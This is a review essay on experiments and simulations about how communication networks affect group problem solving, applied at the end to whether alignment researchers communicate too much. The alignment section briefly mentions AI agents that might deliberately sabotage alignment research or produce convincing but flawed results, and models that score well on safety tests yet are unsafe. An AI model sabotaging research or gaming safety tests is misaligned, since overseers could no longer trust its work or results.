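Zollman's review lists many bandit experiments, but they study people acting alone, and he warns against applying them uncritically to groups. The network experiments he cites on search used landscapes, which are hard to search because they have many possible solutions. He writes that these experiments show limited information can sometimes improve a group's performance. He includes the oil-field game among them, which is a mistake or at least a generous reading, because groups whose networks had shorter paths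 earned more in that game.

Economists have run bandit experiments with groups, mainly to study free riding, in which people leave the costly exploring to others. Players in the oil-field game also had reason to do this. The scientists in Zollman's model don't reason this way, because they use whichever method looks best now and ignore the value of what they or others might learn.

Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009), in *Be My Guinea Pig*, tested this by having two players each decide, in each of two periods, whether to play an uncertain machine. The players valued information less than they should have according to the theory, which makes them somewhat like Zollman's scientists. But they also behaved strategically. When only one of them played the machine in the first period, at least 96% of the time it was the player predicted by the theory. People who can predict who will test a method may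 well leave the testing to that person, in which case a dense network would reduce exploration for a reason that isn't in Zollman's model.

*Experimenting with Strategic Experimentation* describes an experiment that did vary the network, along with group size, to see how each affected risk taking. Participants chose between one safe option and two risky ones. Group size affected risk taking roughly as the theory of free riding predicts, but when some people had more neighbours than others in the same network, participants' behaviour departed substantially from the theory. The task is similar to the one in Zollman's model, but the study measures how much people experiment, while Zollman asks whether the group ends up with the better option.

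Two other experiments use a bandit problem but don't vary the network, so they can't show whether a sparse network is better than a dense one. In *Human Collective Intelligence under Dual Exploration-Exploitation Dilemmas*, groups of five played 100 rounds with 30 machines, only one of which had the highest average payoff. They could see how many members had chosen each machine, and in one condition also how members rated the machines, whereas the scientists in Zollman's model see one another's actual results. *Insights about the common generative rule underlying an information foraging task* compared 47 people working alone with 74 working in pairs on a grid of 165 options.

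### Harm from density, but for another reason

*An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) reports a different kind of experiment, in which denser networks made people who came later in a sequence learn less well. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) describes the design of what seems to be the same experiment. Participants recruited online took turns guessing which of two states was true, after seeing a private clue and some of the earlier participants' guesses. They had a 1 in 4 chance of seeing any given earlier guess in sparse networks and a 3 in 4 chance in dense ones.

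This result resembles Zollman's but probably has a different cause. If the first person guesses wrongly and the next three follow her, a newcomer who sees all four guesses may take them for four independent opinions. People in a dense network see more of these repeated guesses. Zollman's scientists can't make this mistake, because they see the trials themselves and count each one once. They go wrong because they stop collecting evidence, whereas the participants in this experiment got a clue whatever anyone believed.

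Rosenstock and colleagues cite two experiments as evidence for an effect like Zollman's. In the number-guessing experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone, the difficulty was finding a thin peak. In the experiment by Martin Jönsson, Ulrike Hahn and Erik Olsson, people in a small-world network made smaller errors than people in a complete one. Zollman classes the second experiment with those about pooling opinions that people already hold. Both experiments suggest that fewer ties can help, but neither had people choose between two methods, where they could abandon the better one too early.

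### Why a faithful test is difficult

A faithful test would give people one option they know well and another that is slightly better, show them their contacts' results in full, and assign groups to sparse and dense networks. No such test seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026 either. The closest recent network experiment, by He and colleagues, used language models and a map with many hills.

Participants could play ten times per round and face a problem as hard as Zollman's, because ten tries of a machine that pays 51% of the time give about as much information as 1,000 tries of one that pays 50.1% of the time. The obstacle is the number of rounds. Zollman's networks of six took hundreds of rounds on average to become confident in the better method. An experimenter could make the machines easier to tell apart, but that would also remove the effect being measured. Another option is to stop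 early and count the groups that had given up the better machine by then. In the model such a group never goes back to it, though people might.

The test would also need many groups. If the true success rates were 80% in dense networks and 90% in sparse ones, an experimenter would need about 200 groups of each kind to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With six people per group, that is about 2,400 participants. The remedy game had 24 groups in total, and the data science contests had 16.

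Another difficulty is how to pay participants. If each success pays 10 cents, a machine that pays 51% of the time earns a player one cent more per ten tries than one that pays 50% of the time. Few people would care about such a small difference, so they might switch between the machines out of boredom, and both would stay in use whatever the network. The experimenter could raise the stakes, or pay a large prize at the end for naming the better machine. The prize would make participants care about the result, but it would also give them a reason to explore, which Zollman's scientists don't have.

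## Why do the experiments disagree?

The experiments probably disagree because "less connected" meant different things in different studies, and because poor solutions were much easier to leave in some tasks than in others. How people use what they see may matter just as much, but almost all the evidence for that comes from simulations. Researchers who introduced a new task usually also changed the networks, rules and pay, so it is hard to tell which change affected the result.

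The table compares the main experiments. The ties for number guessing are for a group of twelve, and the network figures for the contests are for the usual groups of ten. The network figures for the murder mystery cover only the wheel and the complete network.

| Experiment | Group size | Groups per condition | Ties per person | Mean path length | Task | What people could share | Outcome | Which network won |
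|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 5–18 | 9–28 plays | 2.6 or 11 | 1–3.08 | Find the best number | Guesses and noisy scores | Members near the best peak | One peak: all but the lattice; three peaks: small-world; thin peak: lattice |
| Oil fields | 16 | 29 games | 3 | 2.20–3.87 | Find the best place on a map | Locations and payoffs | Average points, all rounds | Short paths |
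| Data science contests | 10 (once 20) | 8 | 4 or 9 | 1.67 or 1 | Choose variables for a model | Whole models and scores | Best and average final model | Ring |
| Remedy game | 6 | 12 | 1 or 5 | Separate pairs at first, or 1 | Combine ingredients | Remedies, scores, recipes | Reaching and combining both lines | Complete early, pairs later |
| Terrorist plot | 16 | 9–17 games | 2–3.6 | Longest path 3–8 steps | Piece together facts | Facts and theories | Pay for correct answers | Caveman |
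| Murder mystery | 9 | 30 | 1.8 or 8 | 1.78 or 1 | Drop a false lead | Clues and answers | Members with the right answer | Wheel, by an uncertain margin |
| Shortest route | 3 | About 86 trials | 2 or 0 | 1, or no contact | Connect 25 cities | Last routes | Best and average route | Best: breaks or no contact; average: constant contact or breaks |

### How connected was "connected"?

Brackbill and Centola call the contest ring "inefficient" because its mean path length was 1.67, compared with 1 in the complete network. But every network in the oil-field game had a longer mean path length (at least 2.20), including those that Mason and Watts call efficient.

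The groups also differed in size, so the next table shows the share of the other members who could have seen a new solution after one, two and three rounds if everyone who saw it copied it at once.

| Network | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Contest ring of ten | 44% | 89% | 100% |
| Contest ring of twenty | 21% | 42% | 63% |
| Oil fields, shortest paths | 20% | 60% | 100% |
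| Remedy game, before the visits | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The oil-field game compared sparse networks with sparser ones, while the contests compared a ring with the most connected network possible. Even in the fastest oil-field network, a discovery reached no more of the group in the first round than in the contests' ring of twenty. Both results could be right if groups do best somewhere between very sparse and complete networks. In a very sparse network, good solutions arrive too late to be useful, and in a complete one, everybody can give up their own solution in the same round. In Lazer and Friedman's simulation, moderately connected groups did best at intermediate times, and a game of fifteen rounds may well end at such a time.

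Nobody seems to have tested a single search task on the whole range of networks. When He and colleagues repeated the oil-field game with artificial players, they could have added a complete network, but they used only the original eight so they could compare the results with the human data.

The harm may also come from the number of ties rather than path length. The number of ties a person has determines how many others can copy her in the first round, before path length matters. If having many ties is harmful and long paths only slow the spread of solutions, the best network has few ties and short paths, like the networks of the better WikiProjects that Platt and Romero studied.

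The terrorist-plot experiment fits less well. The rewired caveman network had shorter paths than the original and about as many ties per person, yet its groups earned slightly less. However, players in that game had to choose to pass facts on, while the oil-field software automatically showed every result to a player's contacts.

### Leaving a poor solution in one move

Derex and Boyd found that partly connected groups did best, whereas Mason and Watts had found an advantage for better-connected groups on another rugged landscape, an oil-field map. Derex and Boyd explain the difference by noting that every location on that map is one move away from every other. If a group has gathered on a poor hill, one member who tries a distant spot can show the others a better hill.

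In the remedy game, by contrast, a player at the end of one line can reach the end of the other only step by step, and loses points on the way. Derex and Boyd accept that some optimisation problems are like the map, but they argue that technology is not like it, because each invention makes new ones possible.

Good locations on the map were also fairly easy to find by chance. On He and colleagues' hardest maps, about 5% of locations were worth at least 80 of the 100 points. If sixteen people guess at random, the chance that at least one of them lands on such a location in a single round is 1 − 0.95^16 = 56%. A group whose network has short paths loses little by converging early if a single member who keeps exploring has a good chance of finding something better.

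But networks with short paths aren't always best, even when people can reach every solution in one move. In the number-guessing game, people could type any number at any time, and the lattice still did best when the highest scores lay on a thin peak. In the route experiment, people could enter any route, and the best routes found by groups in constant contact were still worse than those found by groups with breaks.

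The experiments may disagree because they differ in the chance that a single attempt at something different from the group's current solution will improve on it. This chance is fairly high on the oil-field map. It is about 3% for a random guess at a thin peak three numbers wide, almost zero for a random route through 25 cities, and exactly zero for a contest participant on a local peak who can change only one variable. Networks with short paths did better where the chance was high, while people with fewer ties or less contact did better where it was low.

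This account fits the search experiments in the table, but it is easy to fit an account to five or six results that are already known. A proper test would run the same task with and without long jumps. The closest to this is the contest trial in which participants could change several variables at once. The ring also won that trial, but the trial compared only one pair of groups.

### Was the oil-field problem too easy or too hard?

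Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf (2014), in *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving*, argue that the network may matter only for problems of moderate difficulty. They repeated Lazer and Friedman's simulation for every value of K from 0 to 19, with 100 landscapes per value and 100 runs per landscape. They compared the line with the complete network by counting the runs in which at least one agent found the best solution.

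At intermediate values of K, the line did better in the long run and worse in the short run. The difference shrank towards zero as the problems became very easy or very hard. The results followed a similar curve when the agents searched for the shortest round trip through up to 20 cities. Agents find the best solution to an easy problem in any network. When a problem is very hard, copying a good solution doesn't help, because agents can't use it to work out where a better one is.

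Herrmann and colleagues also point out that Mason and Watts found no significant difference between the networks in the probability of finding the best location, although it was slightly higher in networks with short paths. Summaries of the oil-field game usually leave this out. The problem may have been too easy or too hard for the network to affect that probability, which could explain why long paths didn't help. The higher pay in short-path networks would then have come from speed, as the results with artificial players also suggest.

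The number-guessing game doesn't follow the same curve, because the network made a difference on its hardest problem, the thin peak. The simulated agents change one digit at a time, so on a very rugged landscape they almost never reach the best solution, whatever their network. But a person who is still guessing at random can hit a thin peak in any round. How difficulty affects the ranking of networks therefore depends on the moves people can make.

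The early experiments with people also conflict on this point. According to Herrmann and colleagues, Heise and Miller found in 1951 that the network made no difference on the most complex problems, while Shaw found in 1954 that it made no difference to accuracy on the simple ones.

### Which score counts?

The oil-field game paid for the average score over all rounds, while the contests paid for the final solution. Their results conflict less when both are judged by the same measure.

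Neither the oil-field experiment nor the contests found a significant difference between networks in whether anyone reached the best possible solution. In the contests, four rings reached it and no complete network did, so the ring did better in four pairs and the other four were tied. If the network made no difference, the same network would do better in all four untied pairs 12.5% of the time. The contests' much smaller p-value of 0.008 comes from comparing how good the solutions were.

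When measured by the group's average score added up over the rounds, the short-path oil-field groups were ahead. The complete networks in the contests were also ahead on this measure until after round 13 of 15. If the contests had ended at round 12 and used this measure, Brackbill and Centola would have reported that the better-connected groups did better.

Whether groups are scored early or late therefore explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. By the last rounds, the rings had clearly better solutions than the complete networks, whereas the groups with long-path networks in the oil-field experiment showed no sign of catching up.

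The ranking of networks can also reverse when a study counts different discoveries instead of measuring how advanced the average member is. In the simulation in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, agents in denser random networks reached a higher average level but together discovered fewer items.

### Copying the best or following the majority

Barkoczi and Galesic showed that the ranking of networks can also depend on which contact a person copies. They put 100 simulated agents on an NK landscape with 15 digits and K = 7, and compared ten networks. One was the complete network. In the other nine, every agent had 19 contacts, so these networks differed only in how their ties were arranged.

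In each of 200 steps, an agent looked at three of its contacts, chosen at random. Under one rule, it considered the highest-scoring contact's solution. Under the other, it considered the most common solution among the three, or none if all three differed. In both cases, the agent adopted the solution only if it was better than its own. Otherwise, it tried changing one digit and kept the change if the score rose.

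Over 1,000 runs, agents that copied their best contact did better in networks with long paths. The average payoff had a correlation of 0.83 with the network's diameter, the number of steps between its two most distant members. When agents followed the majority, the correlation was −0.77, so they did better in networks with short paths. Following the majority gave a higher payoff than copying the best contact in all ten networks.

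This is because the majority rule slows copying. Suppose some share of an agent's contacts hold the best solution found so far, and all the others hold different ones. The table shows roughly how often the agent will consider the best solution in a given step.

| Share of contacts who hold it | Copying the best of three | Following the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 3% |
| 30% | 66% | 22% |
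| 50% | 88% | 50% |

An agent that copies the best can adopt a new solution when only one of its three contacts has it, while an agent that follows the majority needs two contacts to have it. Under the majority rule, a new solution therefore spreads very slowly at first, and the other agents keep searching. *What Makes Groups Successful?* (Barkoczi, Max Planck Institute for Human Development) describes copying the best as a fast strategy that suits a slow network, and following the majority as a slow strategy that suits a fast one. Looking at fewer contacts also slows the spread of solutions. In the complete network, agents that looked at three others did better in the long run than agents that looked at nine, under either rule.

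The simulation accounts well for the contests, where the software pointed out the best visible model and the ring won. It is less convincing for the oil-field game. Barkoczi and Galesic admit that they don't know which strategies the players used. They infer something like the majority rule because Mason and Watts found that players were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts had chosen. But people who simply copied good locations might produce much the same pattern, because good locations attract several people.

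A group can benefit from short paths without using the majority rule. The two statistical programs from He and colleagues didn't count how many contacts had chosen a location, and they still earned more in short-path networks. The simulation also ran for 200 steps, compared with 15 rounds in the game, so a rule that works by delaying agreement had much more time to help.

### Copying or exploring together

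People can also use their contacts to find solutions that none of them has yet. Akçakır and colleagues simulated this with sixteen agents on a grid of 100 × 100 solutions, generated in the same way as Mason and Watts's maps. Each agent and each cell has one of 100 skills, assigned at random. An agent can see the eight cells next to it, and any cell up to six units away that has the same skill as the agent.

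On its turn, an agent collaborates with probability p and otherwise copies. To copy, it compares its best contact's solution with the cells it can see and moves to the highest. To collaborate, it also looks at the cells near its own position that match its contacts' skills, and moves to the highest cell it can see. Collaborating is like asking a colleague from another field what she would try next.

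A collaborating agent can see many more cells when it has more contacts. There are 104 cells within six units of the agent but not next to it, so on average about one of them matches any given skill. Two contacts in a line add about two cells to an agent's view, while fifteen contacts in a complete network add about 14. An agent that sees more cells is less likely to get stuck on a local peak.

The line beat the complete network on both the best and the average solution when agents only copied, but lost on both when they only collaborated. As agents collaborated more often, the complete network overtook the line. The result held when Akçakır and colleagues limited how many contacts an agent could consult at a time, and when they replaced the grid with an NK landscape. But when agents almost never copied, those with poor solutions were left behind because they couldn't adopt somebody else's.

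The complete network's win under pure collaboration doesn't quite replicate Mason and Watts's finding, although Akçakır and colleagues write that it does. Collaborating agents use their contacts' skills but never learn where their contacts are or what they have found. Nothing spreads through the network, so path length can't affect the average score. Everyone in the oil-field game had three contacts, so pure collaboration should have produced the same average in all eight networks.

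A mixture of collaboration and copying could still explain the result, because copying would spread what the agents had found together, and would spread it faster along short paths. The oil-field players copied on about half of their turns, so the model would explain the game only if they also explored together, which nobody has measured directly.

Akçakır and colleagues call for an experiment that limits people to copying, to test whether slower communication then works better. Five years earlier, the contests had come close to this by letting people copy a model but not discuss it. The ring networks' wins in those contests are the closest match so far between an experiment with people and a simulation of how people use their contacts.

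### What the members know

Groups with the same network can differ in whether their members know different things. Garg and colleagues found in 2025 that complementary knowledge predicts a group's performance better than the shape of its network alone, according to *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (Colas, Perez and colleagues, 2026).

Colas and colleagues simulated ten agents playing a game with 720 elements, in which they combined elements into new ones, such as water and fire into steam. After every step, a program selected which records of past attempts to send to each agent. Unlike a fixed network, the program could take into account what each agent already had, for example by sending a recipe only to agents that lacked the ingredients. It could also share less when the group stopped making discoveries.

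They used a language model to write and improve such programs in five separate searches. After 150 steps, groups using the five best programs had discovered on average 33% more elements than groups using the best of five standard arrangements. Groups using the top program had discovered 37% more. The standard arrangements included a random network and pairs with occasional visits, as in the remedy game.

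Colas and colleagues then kept each program's schedule of who sent records to whom, when, and how many, but chose the records at random. The advantage disappeared, so the programs had helped by choosing what to send, and the pattern and timing of contact weren't enough on their own. Because the comparison changed only the content, it doesn't show that networks are unimportant. The programs could also see everything every agent knew, which no manager or journal editor can. The score counted distinct discoveries, so it rewarded steering agents toward different ones.

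The remedy game gives some evidence that the idea holds for people. All twelve partly connected groups had the same network and the same schedule of visits, yet the three whose pairs had all followed the same line had nothing to combine. But separating the pairs also allowed different lines to develop in the other groups. If networks affect performance by changing what people know, knowledge will predict performance better than the network does, even though the network is part of the cause.

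People may also decide not to share what they know. *Optimal network structure for collective performance with strategic information sharing* (Wang, Civilini and colleagues, 2026) models people who estimate the proportions of coloured balls in a box. Everyone draws the same number of balls and can show their draws to their neighbours at a cost. The paper compares all 21 possible connected networks of five people. The complete network gave the smallest errors when everyone shared. When people could choose whether to share and could imitate successful neighbours, the ring was best because members of the complete network shared least.

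In this model, a person's expected error is inversely proportional to the number of draws she sees. If everyone shares, each person sees five sets of draws in the complete network and three in the ring, so her error is 1/5 or 1/3 of the error of a person alone. Nearly all the time, either everyone in a group shares or nobody does. If everyone shares for a fraction t of the time, the average error, as a fraction of the error of a person alone, is 1 − (4/5)t in the complete network and 1 − (2/3)t in the ring. The ring is therefore better if its members share more than 1.2 times as often as members of the complete network.

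Withholding results can't explain the conflict between the oil-field game and the contests, because the software in both automatically showed people's work to their contacts. It could matter outside the laboratory, where people often have reasons to keep a good result to themselves for a while.

### Which explanations have experimenters tested?

When studies differ in task, network and rules all at once, we can't tell which difference explains why their results differ. The best evidence comes from experiments that changed only one thing and kept the rest the same.

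| Possible reason for the disagreement | Has anyone varied it within one experiment on people? |
|---|---|
| Path length | Yes, with three ties per person in the oil-field game, but clustering changed too |
| Number of ties, with path length fixed | No |
| Clustering, with ties nearly fixed | Yes, with the terrorist plot, but path length changed too |
| Shape of the problem | Yes, in the number-guessing game |
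| Reaching distant solutions in one move | No, apart from one pair in the contests |
| Early or late, average or best scores | Needs no new experiment, since researchers can score the same groups in several ways |
| Copying the best or following the majority | No, only in simulations |
| Copying or exploring together | No, only in simulations |
| Spread of knowledge among members | Yes, for producing ideas, but not for finding a known best solution |
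| Being able to save one's own best work | Yes, in the route experiment |

The number-guessing game is the strongest case, because Mason and colleagues had each group play both the one-peak and the three-peak functions in all four networks. The small-world network outperformed the complete one only with three peaks. Differences between people or in pay can't explain that change, but chance might, because the groups played each combination only a few times. In the route experiment, breaks in contact no longer gave people an advantage in finding the best route when a button let them save their work. The task, pay and schedule of contact were the same, so adding the button was enough to change which kind of contact worked best.

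Recent summaries make the evidence sound more settled than this. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, a review of research on groups of people and AI systems, conclude that networks with short paths suit easy problems and networks with long paths suit complex ones. They include the oil-field game in their evidence, although its landscape was rugged and the groups with short paths earned more. Colas and colleagues write that studies consistently find intermediate connectivity better than both isolation and full connectivity. Few of the experiments in the first table compared all three, so most could not have found this.

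## What do the experiments imply for claims about alignment research?

The experiments give alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, a good reason to keep more than one approach going but only a weak reason to communicate less. Arguing from the experiments that these researchers talk to one another too much requires several assumptions about how they choose their work. Most experimenters built those assumptions into the rules of their games, so the games can't show whether the assumptions hold for researchers.

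### What exactly is the claim?

The claim is that a densely connected research community settles on an approach too early, so less communication would improve its results. But a field could settle too early for reasons other than communication. If everyone works on the same approach because the main funder pays for nothing else, less communication between researchers wouldn't help.

The meaning of "densely connected" also matters, because a field can have low density but short paths between researchers. Suppose each of 1,000 researchers in a field exchanges work with 50 random others. The density is only 5%, lower than in any of the main experiments. But two researchers who are not in contact have a 92% chance of sharing a contact, so the mean path length is about 2.0, slightly shorter than in the fastest oil-field network (2.20). Someone who blames short paths should want fewer links between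 distant parts of the field, while someone who blames the number of contacts should want each researcher to follow fewer people.

The experiments support the claim only if alignment researchers copy whole approaches that are visibly succeeding and can tell which ones are. The claim also assumes that researchers rarely return to an approach after dropping it, that they copy because they are in contact, not because of money or jobs, and that there is enough time for the benefits of slower agreement to appear.

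### Has anyone made this argument?

Few writers seem to have applied network models to human alignment researchers in any detail. Related arguments appear in informal comments on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, where many people in the field publish. One example is the worry that people who try to keep up with every popular topic have less time to specialise.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) comes closest to the subject. It draws on an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and saw a risk of "epistemic monoculture", in which everybody comes to think alike. But the 2026 paper's remedy is more communication, with researchers required to share their work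 publicly so that outsiders can check and challenge it.

Alignment researchers may have had many ties to each other and few to other scientists. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, most academics dismissed alignment until quite recently as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. If that is the problem, more contact with outsiders would probably add variety, just as visitors in the remedy game helped when they came from a pair that had developed a different line of remedies.

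*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) applies the idea to research by AI systems. Citing work in social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things, it warns that too much communication can lead to premature consensus. It recommends spreading research over competing approaches and choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models. Reviewers would record their judgments before seeing anyone else's.

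These are sensible precautions, but only the last one limits communication. The others address the risk that AI agents may make the same mistakes because they share a model or training data. Such agents can agree without any contact. When He and colleagues had a language model play the oil-field game, nearly every copy made the same first guess before it had any information from the others.

A shared adviser can have a similar effect on people. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulated scientists who coordinated on an AI system's recommendations. They made faster progress at first but converged too early. The AI system helped in the long run only if the problem consisted of largely separate parts, the scientists used the system in moderation, and each of them covered only a small part of the problem. When each scientist had broader expertise, together they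 already explored most of the possibilities, so the recommendations added little and made them more alike. Cutting the ties between these scientists wouldn't remove the cause of this convergence, because they would all still consult the same AI system.

Hallgren (2026), in *Open Problems in AI-Mediated Epistemic Resilience*, also uses network structure to explain how groups could lose the ability to correct their errors, but he discusses societies that get their information through AI, not alignment researchers. So the claim that human alignment researchers should hear less from one another is better treated as a possible inference from the models than as an established position.

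### Copying without a score

Lazer and Friedman's agents copy a neighbour's entire solution as soon as they see a higher score, and in the data science contests most members of the complete networks did the same in the first round.

Researchers probably copy more loosely. An alignment researcher may borrow a colleague's technique for examining a model's internals but use it on a different question. The leaders in the route experiment did something similar when they took one good stretch from a route that was worse overall. This kind of copying spreads useful ideas without making everyone's work the same. Nobody seems to have measured how often alignment researchers adopt a whole approach rather than part of one.

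Much of their work is also hard to score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research includes important fuzzy tasks, many of which are hard to supervise. Automated research could therefore produce results that look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. They argue that this could happen even if the agents don't deliberately sabotage the work. Researchers have the same difficulty judging such work when people produce it.

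Some parts of the field do have scores, such as tests of how often a model obeys harmful requests. The contests are a reasonable analogy for those parts, although a model with a high test score may not be safe in use. The murder mystery experiment is probably a better guide to the rest of the field. Participants had to judge for themselves what the clues meant, and those who saw eight contacts agree on a suspect nearly always agreed too. A group can therefore agree too early even without a misleading score. If alignment researchers do this, they are relying on one another's opinions rather than copying a solution that scored higher than their own.

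### Can a field return to an approach it has dropped?

The advantage of sparse networks is clearest when a group can't undo its mistake, as in the contests and in Zollman's model. Better-connected groups did well in the oil-field game, where any player could leave a crowded hill in one move.

Alignment research seems to lie in between. Papers and code remain available after their authors have moved on, and a new student can take up an idea that everyone else has abandoned. If each researcher has a 1% chance per year of returning to a particular abandoned approach, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 18% in a field of 20 people and 87% in a field of 200. An approach is therefore less likely to stay abandoned as the field grows, although one person may not be enough to make it work or to convince anyone else.

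AI researchers largely dropped neural networks around 1970 and took them up again in the 1980s. A field can return to an approach it dropped, but this may take more than a decade. One reason suggested by the knot-tying experiment is that difficult skills decline when few people are left to teach them. A newcomer may learn from a paper what the researchers did, but not how to do it well.

### Is it the network or the money?

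No player in these experiments had to persuade a funder or find a job. An alignment researcher may choose a popular topic because a mentor can supervise it, a company is hiring for it, or a prize rewards it. Ahmed and colleagues found close-knit networks, but also prize competitions and a reliance on reputation, which could produce the same agreement among researchers. Nobody seems to have separated these influences.

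The experiments suggest that rewards matter. Complete networks fell behind in the remedy game, where trying a second line meant giving up points, but not in the totem-pole game, where failed attempts carried no penalty. The two games differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of rewards. But it suggests that a funder could preserve variety by paying some people to work on a less popular approach. Researchers could then keep sharing everything, so news would not spread more slowly.

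If communication is the cause, funding a second approach might fail, because its researchers could still lose confidence in it after hearing that everyone else had chosen the first. The remedy would then have to protect the researchers' independence as well as fund them.

### Would the benefits arrive in time?

The better-connected groups were usually ahead early in the game, even in the experiments where they finished behind. This matters for alignment because some researchers expect dangerous AI systems within a few years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a well-connected field has a 60% chance of solving a problem by year 4 and makes no progress after that, while a less connected field has an 80% chance but needs until year 10. If people will need the solution sometime after year 4, the less connected field is the better choice only if the chance that they will need it before year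 10 is below 25%, because 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.6. Someone who expects a short deadline should therefore be less willing to accept slower communication, even if she believes it leads to better solutions in the end.

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) offers a way around this trade-off. Exploring alternatives can delay human researchers for years, but AI agents can explore many in parallel, at a cost the paper describes as often negligible. That seems too optimistic for experiments that need months of computing or careful human judgment. The paper's proposal to use a community of different models is more convincing, since copies of a single model may all explore the same few ideas.

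### From an hour to a career

Participants in the experiments played for about an hour and lost a minute or a few cents when an attempt failed, whereas a researcher whose project fails can lose several years and perhaps a job. Researchers may therefore explore less than the participants did, which would make early agreement more likely. That possibility is a reason to take the claim more seriously outside the laboratory.

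But other differences suggest the opposite. Participants usually started with the same tools and no special knowledge, while researchers come from different fields and have different skills. Researchers can also argue with one another, test a popular idea for months before adopting it, and combine methods in ways that the software in the contests didn't allow. In Akçakır and colleagues' simulation, groups that explored together did better with more ties.

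The problem also changes in alignment research. A method for controlling one generation of AI systems may stop working on the next, and an approach that researchers rejected may become useful. The route experiment had no such change, because every route had a fixed length. The murder mystery did include one, but the game lasted only fifteen minutes and its players had no reputation to lose.

Results also spread much faster in alignment research, relative to the time needed to produce them. In the contests, a solution took at least one round to pass from one person to the next, which was as long as it took to try a new one. An alignment researcher may spend six months on a project and then post the result online, where anyone can read it the same day. Longer chains of contacts would therefore hardly slow its spread. To slow it, researchers would have to delay publication or deliberately avoid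 reading one another's papers, and both would lead to more duplicated work. A duplicated search wasted a minute in the terrorist-plot experiment, but two teams that unknowingly run the same project could each waste half a year.

The experiments show ways a group can go wrong, and some of these probably occur in research too. But they don't show which network would be best for a field that works on a problem for ten years. The ranking of networks changed from one short game to another, so there is little reason to expect a particular ranking to hold for a whole field.

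### What happened in drug research?

Field studies avoid the artificial setting of the laboratory, but researchers don't assign the networks. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) checked published claims about how drugs affect genes against a large programme of automated experiments. A typical claim is that benzo(a)pyrene, a pollutant in smoke, reduces the expression of the gene SLC22A3. The researchers counted a claim as successful if the automated experiments showed an effect in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

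For the part of the study about networks, they used 2,493 claims that more than one paper supported and whose effects in the automated experiments were consistent across conditions. These claims came from 1,282 articles. They measured how far two papers overlapped by dividing the number of authors they shared by the total number of different authors. The independence of the papers on a claim is then

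independence = 1 − (sum of the overlaps of all pairs)/(number of pairs)

Suppose three papers support a claim, and two of them come from teams of four with two members in common. Those two papers have six different authors between them and share two, an overlap of 0.33. The other two pairs of papers have no overlap, so the independence is 1 − 0.33/3 = 0.89. Danchev and colleagues also measured centralisation, which is how unequally the papers on a claim were distributed among their authors. It is high when a few people wrote most of the papers.

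The odds of success for a claim from the most centralised community were 0.36 times those for a claim from the least centralised (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.48). If a claim from the least centralised community had a 75% chance of success, one from the most centralised would have a 52% chance. Claims from the most independent authors had 6.3 times the odds of success of claims from the least independent. When Danchev and colleagues put all their measures into one model, centralisation and the amount of published support accounted for most of the effect of the others.

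This is good evidence that several papers by the same people are worth less than several papers by different people. It is weaker evidence that communication harms research, because independent teams can read all of one another's papers. The result may even follow from counting the evidence correctly, without any effect of communication. Suppose each independent team gets the direction of an effect right 70% of the time, and both directions are equally likely beforehand. If four such teams agree, they are right about 97% of the time, whereas one team that publishes the same result four times is still right only 70% of the time.

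Danchev and colleagues also found that research on a claim ended up more centralised when the same people had written both the original paper and its first confirmation. The average on their measure was 0.62, compared with 0.40 when the authors were independent. They suggest that outsiders may avoid a topic that one group has claimed. But part of the difference is automatic, because anyone who wrote both papers already has more papers on the claim than most others do.

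Another limit is that many of the claims come from the same articles, so they are not fully separate evidence. A field can also produce reliable results about the wrong questions. In the mathematical model in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, the reproducibility rate has no causal effect on which theory scientists choose in the long run. An alignment team could find a highly replicable way to improve a test score that has little to do with safety. Danchev and colleagues also note that repeated collaborations tend to be more productive, so breaking them up would probably make some research more reliable but reduce the amount produced.

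### What happened on Wikipedia?

Platt and Romero studied a different outcome, the quality of what a group produces. They defined two editors as connected if both had edited the same article. They measured a WikiProject's performance by the share of its articles that had reached "good" or "featured" status. The wider community of Wikipedia editors awards these statuses.

A statistical model of 1,179 projects controlled for the numbers of articles, editors and revisions, among other things. On logarithmic scales, projects with an average number of collaborators one standard deviation higher had performance 0.7 standard deviations lower. A similar increase in mean path length was associated with performance 0.33 standard deviations lower. The first result partly supports the idea that people can have too many contacts, but the second goes against the idea that groups do better when information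 spreads more slowly.

The number of collaborators may not measure communication well. If an article has 500 editors, each is counted as a collaborator of the other 499, even if most of them never communicated. A few very popular articles can therefore considerably raise a project's average number of collaborators. Platt and Romero controlled for the average number of editors per article, but this average is a poor indicator of how many editors the most popular articles have.

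Wikipedia also differs from alignment research because editors have to agree on one current version of each article, while alignment researchers can work on rival approaches for years. When Platt and Romero simulated agents who voted on a single shared solution, more ties per agent led to slightly better solutions, the opposite of the pattern on Wikipedia. They take this to mean that either real editors behave differently from the simulated agents or something else matters more than the number of ties.

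### What to share, and when to agree

The experiments support caution about early agreement because a group may not notice that it has settled on a poor solution. Players in the remedy game's complete networks were still earning good scores after their progress had stopped. Alignment researchers may get even less warning if their mistakes are as hard to detect as Bowkis and colleagues fear. With little effort, they could write down their own judgment of an approach before reading anyone else's, and then discuss it as much as they liked.

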